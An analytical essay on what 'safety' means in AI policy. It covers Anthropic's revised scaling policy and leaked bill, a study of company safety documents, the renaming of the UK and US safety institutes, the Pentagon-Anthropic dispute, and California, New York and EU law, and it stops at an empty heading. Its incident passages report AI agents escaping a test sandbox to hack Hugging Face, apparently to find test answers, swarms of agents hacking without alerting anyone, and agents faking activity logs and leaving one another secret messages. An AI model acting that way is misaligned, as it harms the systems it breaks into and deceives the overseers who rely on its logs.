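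The first reason, ambiguity, justifies the change less than the other two do. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a cautious company could treat it as dangerous, and Anthropic says it did this by adding safeguards in the unclear cases. Ambiguity explains why the thresholds failed to persuade outsiders, but Anthropic dropped the pause mostly because pausing alone had become too great a disadvantage. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

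Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped design the original policy, argues that the old rules created enormous pressure to declare that a model lacked the dangerous ability, because admitting that it had the ability could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But if he is right about the incentive, a strict pledge can make a company's test results less trustworthy, and a weaker one might lead the company to measure more honestly.

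Anthropic has changed the standard in its safety claim. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk at an acceptable level. Under the new one, Anthropic promises the safeguards it believes it can achieve alone, and it concedes that these may be inadequate. A reader who sees only that the company "follows its Responsible Scaling Policy" would miss the difference.

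People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI policy, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many well-informed outsiders think it did. In the company's defence, the policy had always allowed for revision, including when competitors made no similar commitments. Yet one critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If so, the employees were claiming that Anthropic would pause, when the text supported only the narrower claim that it would pause unless it first changed the policy.

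California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but Gallagher notes that it didn't submit its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Instead, it wrote a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's legal obligations are therefore set out in the vaguer document, while its more detailed promises are voluntary. Anyone who relies on a company's "safety framework" should ask which document the speaker means and what happens if the company departs from it.

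### What 75 company documents contain

These cases come from critics who were looking for failures, so they can't show how companies usually write about safety. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) took a more systematic approach, using market-share data to choose three companies with popular chatbots: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed other businesses, and Perplexity because they considered it a search engine.

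For each company, they searched its website through Google for pages containing any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability or mitigation. They collected the top 25 results and excluded duplicates, broken pages, marketing and material by outside authors. The final set, complete by July 2025, had 75 documents: 38 updates such as blog posts about policy changes, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 help or research pages. (Three times 25 is already 75, so they must have replaced whatever they excluded, but they don't explain how.)

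The researchers then used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading for studying how language creates and protects power. One researcher read a random sample and drafted a list of codes, or labels for passages, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". A second researcher helped revise the list. The two then separately coded five more documents per company, revised the list again and repeated the exercise before the first researcher coded the whole set. Another round of coding covered style, including metaphors. Finally, the team compared the codes across documents and considered what the companies had left out.

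De and colleagues found that the companies describe responsibility as something everyone shares. The companies say that governments should provide guidance, users should follow the rules and report problems, and researchers should collaborate. They are much vaguer about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify actual harm. The companies list many things they will do to prevent harm but seldom say who would face consequences if it happened.

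The companies also invite regulation while trying to limit it. Anthropic wrote that rules should be "as surgical as possible", and Google warned that the wrong liability rules could stifle innovation or even reduce safety. On most questions Google preferred self-regulation or rules written jointly with government, though it conceded that leaving the most transformative uses of AI to companies would be undemocratic.

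The documents present risk as an endless cycle of testing, release, feedback and improvement. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and presented gradual release as a way to learn the rest. De and colleagues think this gives companies room to fail. They also argue that the companies build their authority by naming expert committees and comparing AI to nuclear power and aircraft, which makes the companies seem like the technology's natural guardians.

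The finding about accountability is the most useful because anyone can check it. An evaluator can read a company's safety page and see whether the company states who pays, or who loses their job, if the product injures someone.

The study's scope is wider than its title suggests. A page could qualify by containing "trust" or "responsibility" without mentioning safety. One quotation is OpenAI's privacy assurance that it doesn't train its models on business customers' data by default. De and colleagues chose this broad scope because they regard safety as closely tied to inclusion, transparency and accountability. Their results therefore describe how three companies write about responsible conduct in general, and can't show how often "safe" has one meaning rather than another.

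The method also makes it hard for a company to be judged favorably. De and colleagues read claims of expertise as a bid for authority and admissions of uncertainty as an excuse prepared in advance. They may be right in both cases, but they don't say what a document by honest writers would look like. By their own numbering, Anthropic asks for "surgical" rules and urges governments to act promptly in the same document. A reader could take it as an attempt to weaken regulation or to bring it about.

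They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and don't generalise, and that public documents can't reveal internal practice. They don't report how often the two coders agreed, and they have no comparison group. Airlines, charities and government departments may write about their own responsibilities in the same way, in which case the style would tell us little about AI companies.

### Who gains from talk of safety

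Critics accuse AI companies of using safety to win customers or to shape regulation against their rivals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" that it is now dropping. She argues that its policies always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on everyday harm, such as chatbot errors.

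Khlaaf's complaint is partly about which sense of safety matters. A company can care sincerely about biological weapons and still neglect ordinary errors, so a narrow focus doesn't show that its concern is fake. Anthropic responds to the idea that its policy was only for show by pointing to the filters against chemical and biological weapons that it built to comply with the policy, and to the similar policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months. The filters are better evidence than the other companies' policies, because those companies could have copied a policy that was only for show.

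The second charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get rules that would damage startups. LaCroix and colleagues, coming from the opposite political direction, argue more broadly that stories of superintelligent machines, whether hopeful or terrifying, make the industry seem more important than it is and bring it money.

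Rules can favour large companies because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose testing and audits cost $10 million a year. A startup with sales of $20 million would spend half its revenue on them, while a company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.02%. However, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's proposed framework covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The startup would therefore pay nothing. A challenger with sales of just over $500 million would pay 2%, a hundred times the largest company's share. The rules could therefore hold back mid-sized rivals, but would hardly affect the startups that Sacks worries about.

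Anthropic has also supported rules that would bind it. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, although it would have preferred a federal law. ControlAI accuses the company of lobbying against safety standards in California, but its list omits Anthropic's cautious support for an earlier bill, the amended SB 1047, which Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. Anthropic could still have a commercial motive, since a company that already publishes a safety framework gives up little by supporting a law that makes everyone publish one.

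### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. The draft is a good test of the capture charge because a company reveals more about what it wants when it writes a bill than when it comments on someone else's.

Anthropic's proposed bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, report the results and submit to independent evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the outcome. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's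 control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a court order. The law would also override some state laws.

The objections came largely from people who want strong regulation. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that harms such as AI-powered fraud wouldn't count. It also notes that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Mowshowitz argued in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company seemed to fear enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against anyone.

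Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's version "pretty reasonable" but weaker in two important respects, the powers to write detailed rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. He thought its provisions on auditors' access to information were better.

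Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied to the criticism point by point, and Mowshowitz reproduces much of the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the damage threshold came from existing California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He said the power to halt a model needed court supervision to prevent abuse, but the bar for using that power shouldn't be so high that nobody ever did. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which Mowshowitz accepts is a big improvement on earlier proposals. Cimino promised new wording on state laws. A Russian news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), quotes him conceding that the original wasn't precise enough.

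According to the same report, Sacks attacked the draft from the other side, saying that its lower bar for counting a system as a frontier model could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups.

Both camps suspect self-interest, but they expect it to produce different laws. Anthropic would have proposed strict rules that only a rich company could follow if it wanted to burden its rivals, and weak enforcement if it wanted to protect itself. The draft fits the second theory better, and the company had a recent reason to be cautious, since Washington had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

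But Bullock's explanation fits just as well. Someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the emergency powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them. Critics could establish from what the bill would allow that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on shutdowns, but they couldn't tell from the text which reason moved its drafters.

### Why a motive does not settle the claim

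A company that profits from calling its chatbot safe may still have a safe chatbot. Its motive affects how strong its claim is as evidence, and a short calculation shows how.

Suppose that an evaluator thinks, before hearing from the company, that there is a 70% chance that the chatbot meets a stated standard. If the company would say "it meets the standard" 95% of the time whether or not this was true, hearing it changes nothing:

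0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 70%

If the company would say so in only half of the cases where the chatbot failed, its statement would be worth something:

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 82%

A strong motive can therefore make an assertion worthless as evidence, but it doesn't lower the probability below 70%. To conclude that the chatbot fails, the evaluator needs evidence of failure. A trial by independent testers keeps its value as evidence whatever the company hoped to gain from it. The same applies to critics, since a rival or a campaign group can have a motive for calling a product unsafe and still be right.

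Sincerity matters more for promises, because nobody can test a future decision. To judge whether a company is sincere about safety, an evaluator can look for actions that would be expensive or pointless if the company used the word only for show. Delaying a profitable release because of a failed test is strong evidence of sincerity, especially if the company published the pass mark in advance. A blog post about responsibility is weak evidence, because a cynical company would publish one too.

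Internal records would help, so De and colleagues suggest that later researchers observe and interview developers. A company probably means what it says about a limit if its managers describe the limit to staff in the same terms as they use in public, and refuse exceptions when a launch is at stake. It is probably insincere if its lobbyists ask for exemptions from the tests it recommends to others. An evaluator can also check whether the company gives outsiders the power to publish bad news about it.

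Even costly conduct can be strategic, since a bank or hospital may pay more for a supplier with a reputation for being careful. Sincere people can also weaken a promise, as Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's new policy suggests. A buyer who can't tell whether a company is sincere or strategic can ask for a promise that is expensive to break, such as a contract that requires the supplier to refund the fee if it lowers a stated safeguard.

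## How governments and political movements use the word

Governments also choose what they mean by "safety", and they can set up a public body based on that meaning. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models before and after release. The UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

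The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives "AI safety" a very broad definition. It covers work to understand, prevent or reduce any harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. "AI security" means only protecting AI systems from attackers. The paper plans early tests in four areas:

- *Dual-use capabilities:* how much a model helps with cybercrime, weapons or disinformation.
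- *Societal impacts:* bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological harm and effects on democracy.
- *System safety and security:* how well safeguards stand up to attack.
- *Loss of control:* whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention.

The institute had no power to stop a release, and it did not intend to declare any system "safe".

### Safety as censorship

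By June 2024, "safety" had become a partisan word in the United States. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compares it to "election integrity", which everyone supports but each side defines differently. Developers had added guardrails to stop chatbots repeating lies and hate speech and image generators showing every professional as white. An overcorrected image generator might draw America's founding fathers as Black. Critics on the right took such results as proof that the big companies' AI was "woke", and Elon Musk led an effort to make "AI safety" mean removing these limits on speech. He argued that an AI should not be taught to say untrue things, even when the truth is politically incorrect.

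Musk's position, restated as a completed claim, is that a chatbot is unsafe for the public if its developer trains it to give false answers for political reasons. Testers could check this by asking factual questions whose answers embarrass one political side or the other, with the guardrails on and off. The picture of the founders would fail, but that doesn't show that correcting for bias requires falsehood. An image generator could show a variety of people when asked for a doctor and still draw the founders accurately. The same standard applies to Musk's company, xAI, which released a coding model despite the model's poor score for honesty.

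The Trump administration made the charge part of its purchasing policy. In July 2025 the president signed an order "to prevent woke AI in the Federal government", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as barring federal use of models with ideological biases or social agendas. Bias was still a reason for the government to reject a model, but officials now used the word to mean political slant rather than unequal treatment of groups, its meaning in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

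Vice President JD Vance made a broader attack in February 2025, at a later summit in the same series, in Paris. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* quotes him as saying that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won by building, and gave reliable power plants and chip factories as examples. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who wrote the paper, reply that power plants are reliable because engineers apply safety methods to them. Their reply works against Vance if he meant safety work in general, but not if he meant speech rules or research on human extinction.

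### Britain changes "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025, the same week as Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) thought his message very similar to the one from Paris. Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The government's documents and the AI Security Institute's current website show what changed:

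| Area of work | 2023 plan | February 2025 statement | Website now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse | included | included, with a new team on criminal misuse | included |
| Strength of safeguards | included | not mentioned | included |
| Loss of control | included | included, as a risk for the future | included |
| Manipulation and influence on opinion | included | not mentioned | included |
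| Bias and discrimination | included | left to other government programmes | not listed |

The institute has clearly dropped its focus on bias. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was handling through a fairness competition and its work on AI assurance. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he also insisted the institute's work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among those who objected.

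Kyle's "always" is wrong about the institute's published plans, but it could be true of how the staff spent their time. Ian Hogarth, who has chaired the institute since it opened, said its focus had been on security from the start. Anyone could test this by counting how many of the institute's evaluations before February 2025 measured bias. If hardly any did, the renaming mostly cancelled work the institute had promised but not done.

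The word "security" also changed its meaning. In 2023 the government used "AI security" for protecting AI systems from attackers. Kyle used "security" for protecting the country from people who use AI to make weapons, break into computers or commit fraud, all of which had counted as "safety" under the earlier definition. That is why the institute could change its name and keep most of its tests. (In Chinese, where *anquan* covers both words, it might not have needed a new sign.)

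The institute has kept more of the research that matters to people worried about extinction than its new name might suggest. It still studies alignment, ways to control a model that isn't fully aligned, and whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight. It has £66 million a year and over £15 million for research grants.

### The American institute gets two new names

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said at Bletchley that it would work with the British one on safety standards, testing and information sharing, for the sake of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complains that "censorship and regulations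 have been used under the guise of national security". The complaint is odd because he goes on to promise that AI will stay secure by the government's national security standards.

The announcement uses "safety" only in the institute's old name. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" seemed to exclude loss of control, but that risk may now qualify. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* reports that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that swarms of its agents had worked together to hack another company and OpenAI itself without alerting anyone.

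Lutnick also gave the center the new tasks of comparing American models with those of rival countries, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology abroad. The last task creates a conflict of interest, because a body that defends an industry overseas has a reason to report favorably on its products.

The center's testing changed less than its name. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie interpreted the announcement as keeping the core mission under a new name. A year later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two sources who said the center was still testing frontier models as it had since the Biden years.

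The changes that mattered most to the public came in 2026, while the center's name stayed the same. In April the White House removed the center's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June administration officials, including the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments, although its internal testing continued. Some officials thought the cyber director and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation.

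The center got its second new name in the autumn, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan for three senior staff to report to White House officials. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center had no permanent head and still wasn't publishing. It receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. (Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one.)

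Critics of the move to the White House fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others expect the president's attention to bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Either way, outsiders have lost evidence. Even if a company has passed a demanding government test, a buyer who can't see the method or the score has to trust the company's account of it.

### "Super Intelligence"

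The second renaming followed an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, he had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute, imposes no duties on private parties and has no penalties. For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same definition in federal law as "artificial intelligence". Trump said on social media that anyone who uses the old term is "THE ENEMY", but he didn't mention any punishment. The order could have a real effect later, because it gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, though only Congress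 can adopt one.

Even as a label, the new term makes safety claims harder to interpret. AI developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the legal definition that the order borrows, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. The Blueprint's sepsis model would qualify. If a federal agency reported that Super Intelligence was safe for use on hospital wards, it might mean the sepsis model, while a reader from the industry might think it meant a system smarter than every doctor. Confusion is also possible in the other direction, because Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and under the federal definition that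 ban would also cover the sepsis model.

Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella found both terms on one State Department page, and found that half the projects the Energy Department announced as advancing "Super Intelligence" had "AI" in their names. Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Companies that bid for federal contracts have more reason to care, because the federal order says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Arnold & Porter therefore advises them to choose their words carefully.

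### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed because they wanted to protect different things. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describe the litigation.

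Neither side put its case in the form of a completed claim, but both can be reconstructed from what they asked for:

- *Anthropic:* as long as the military uses Claude, people whom autonomous weapons might harm and Americans whom the government might watch are adequately protected only if the government rules out those two uses.
- *The government:* as long as American forces depend on Claude, they are adequately protected only if its maker cannot interfere with how it works.

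The government set out its standard in a presidential memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says departments must ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on.

Both claims could be true. A developer's influence over its model can protect civilians from misuse of the model and also endanger a soldier whose equipment stops working during an operation. Investigators could test part of the government's claim by checking who holds the copy of Claude that the military runs, who can update it, and whether Anthropic could change it unnoticed. They should ask the same questions about other suppliers, because every developer influences its models by training them. The government could reply that a supplier with declared objections to some military uses is more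 likely to interfere than one with none. That is reasonable, but the argument needs evidence about Anthropic's conduct as well as its opinions.

A promise about use also differs from a switch that turns the model off. The Pentagon could accept a written ban on mass surveillance and still run a copy of Claude that Anthropic couldn't change or turn off. This would address the government's worry about interference and give Anthropic its assurances, though the company would have to trust the Pentagon to keep them. Since the government refused any restrictions, the two sides also disagree about who should decide what a military AI may do, and inspecting the software can't settle that.

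Each side has won a court ruling. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is safe for the people a weapon is used against.

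### Do loose definitions weaken military standards?

Khlaaf and West argue against the developers' altered definition of safety, starting with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk, and society, through its representatives and regulators, should decide how much of it to tolerate. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in ordinary life.

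No comparable public decision exists for AI, so Khlaaf and West think the developers have made it themselves, which the two call "safety revisionism". Military engineers use "safety" to mean preventing a system from doing damage in a particular setting, while AI companies often use it to mean alignment or tests of a model's general capabilities. "Red-teaming" used to mean staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation could detect it and respond, but AI companies use it to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Engineers write a safety case to show that a system meets a target already set, but Google DeepMind's framework describes setting a target based on the safety case. An official who recognises these terms could assume that the model has met the old standards and approve it.

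The table below illustrates the gap in standards. Engineers grade a protective function by its Safety Integrity Level (SIL), which limits how often the function may fail when needed. The last column uses the 3/*n* rule to calculate how many trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a function meets the limit.

| Level | Highest permitted chance of failure when needed | Failure-free trials needed |
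|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1% | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

A filter that stops 96% of harmful requests fails 4% of the time, so it would reach only SIL 1, the lowest level. A test of 500 requests with no failures would support SIL 2 at best, and only if the requests resembled those the system would receive in the field. Such a result would not prove that a model was fit to help choose targets.

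It is less clear whether officials actually make this mistake. Khlaaf and West point to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate general AI models for defence. It tested broad capabilities instead of following traditional safety practice, and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. But they concede that few details are available about how that unit will test models. They also quote the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use, so at least one senior official was not misled by the vocabulary. Better evidence of the mistake would be a procurement file showing that someone accepted a company's "safety case" in place of the one that military rules require.

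The dispute with Anthropic doesn't fit the argument well either, because the developer wanted tighter limits and the government refused them. A department that wants to move quickly can lower its standards without misusing the word "safety". But the dispute supports Khlaaf and West's complaint about who decides, since a company and a government department were negotiating over autonomous weapons without the public's involvement.

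They also refuse to treat average human performance as the standard for a military system, because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. Suppose a target-recognition program makes half as many mistakes as human analysts, but most of its mistakes involve ambulances. A commander would want to know about the lower error rate, but the average alone wouldn't show the reason not to use the program. The comparison with humans is useful evidence as long as the evaluator also reports which mistakes the machine makes.

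### Whose power the word serves

Political groups now accuse one another of using safety, or the rejection of it, to gain power. Those who distrust talk of safety disagree about who benefits from it. According to Texas Public Radio, effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible because they expect it to cure diseases and raise living standards. The "tech right" shares their optimism and adds that regulation could let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, whom the station places in this group, also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. Musk thinks talk of safety benefits censors.

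Researchers in AI ethics, such as Timnit Gebru, want more attention to biased software, exploited workers and mass surveillance. Some of them think warnings about a future superintelligence help companies by distracting the public from harms the companies are already causing. They would agree with the accelerationists that extinction gets too much attention, but they would disagree with almost everything else the accelerationists want.

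People on the other side think that dropping safety leaves powerful companies or officials unchecked. They include researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that an AI more intelligent than people could become autonomous, and many effective altruists, who often fund the research. In September 2026 the Defense Department endorsed "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a post. But people outside that movement, including some on the right, also worry about unchecked companies. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, appeared with Sanders that month to demand strict limits on AI development. Bannon's wing of the right worries about jobs, children and the political power of technology companies. He wants to cut China off from American AI, whereas Sanders wants a treaty with China.

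Supporters of the "AI as a normal technology" view reject both the utopian and the catastrophic predictions.

These accusations can be partly tested. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support, and a company that talked about safety only for show would have little reason to want a stronger government tester. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political fund that campaigns against people who want AI regulation. The two actions are consistent if the company prefers voluntary testing to binding rules.

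If dropping the word "safety" serves those in power, we would expect the public to learn less afterwards. That has not obviously happened in Britain, where the renamed institute still publishes its research and testing tools. In the United States the public reports did stop, but a year after "safety" was removed from the center's name, and the officials who stopped them were the ones who wanted to give security more weight.

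## What the law does with the word

Legislators, regulators and judges dealt with the word "safe" long before anyone applied it to chatbots, and they rarely try to settle what it means. American law usually replaces the word with a defined harm, forbids it, demands proof from whoever uses it, or ignores it as empty praise.

### Replacing the word with a defined harm

SB 53, the law California passed after the veto of SB 1047, doesn't require AI models to be safe. Its main duties concern "catastrophic risk". In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

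- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Summaries often obscure the statute's requirement that a catastrophic risk involve both the casualties and one of the three kinds of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, for example, lists them as alternatives. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations would fall outside the definition both because the deaths would not come from a single incident and because they would not come from any of the listed conduct.

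The definition also excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook, as long as the other source isn't a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous information by showing that a rival's chatbot also provides it.

California's SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general enforces the ban, and the law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for large developers at $1 million per violation.

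An evaluator can check such statements against documents the law requires. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outsiders. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to change a threshold without notice. But each developer sets its own thresholds and may redact trade secrets, so an evaluator can more easily use the documents to show that a company broke its own rules than to show that the rules were good enough.

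### A hack below the threshold

The definition had its first serious test in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in about four days.

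A large developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

That is plainly right for three of the four kinds of incident in the law, which require death, bodily injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which news summaries tend to omit, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if no one gets hurt. KQED explains the gap partly by saying that the law excludes safety evaluations, but the law excludes only deception during an evaluation *designed to elicit* deception, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking.

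Later in August, according to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This arguably looks like the fourth kind of incident, and the official did not have METR's report when he spoke. It is harder to say whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because the law gives no number for that. The numerical part of the definition was easy to apply but did not cover the hack, and people can disagree about whether the part without a number did.

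California may lower its threshold for reporting incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September the governor asked how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". In November a panel that included Alondra Nelson, who had led the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, recommended wider reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the panel wants to cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The legislature would have to pass these recommendations.

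### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act became law in its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version set a narrower standard, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the final version copies the term "catastrophic risk" from California. New York's definition may differ from California's in being partly circular, because in the summary in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a model's evasion of control counts only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

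New York also gives a regulator more power to fill in details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's financial services department can write rules under the act as well as enforce it. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, says that the attorney general enforces the act and that private citizens can't sue under it.

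The EU AI Act uses the much wider term "systemic risk", which means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Its duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and it set August 2026 as the date for the European Commission to start enforcing them.

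Widespread discrimination by a very large model could be a systemic risk under the EU's definition, but it could never fall under California's. The EU's definition has no threshold like California's 50 casualties or $1 billion, so an evaluator can't tell from it how much discrimination would qualify. A 2025 code of practice narrows the gap between the two definitions in practice. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three closely resemble California's list.

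### Forbidding the bare word

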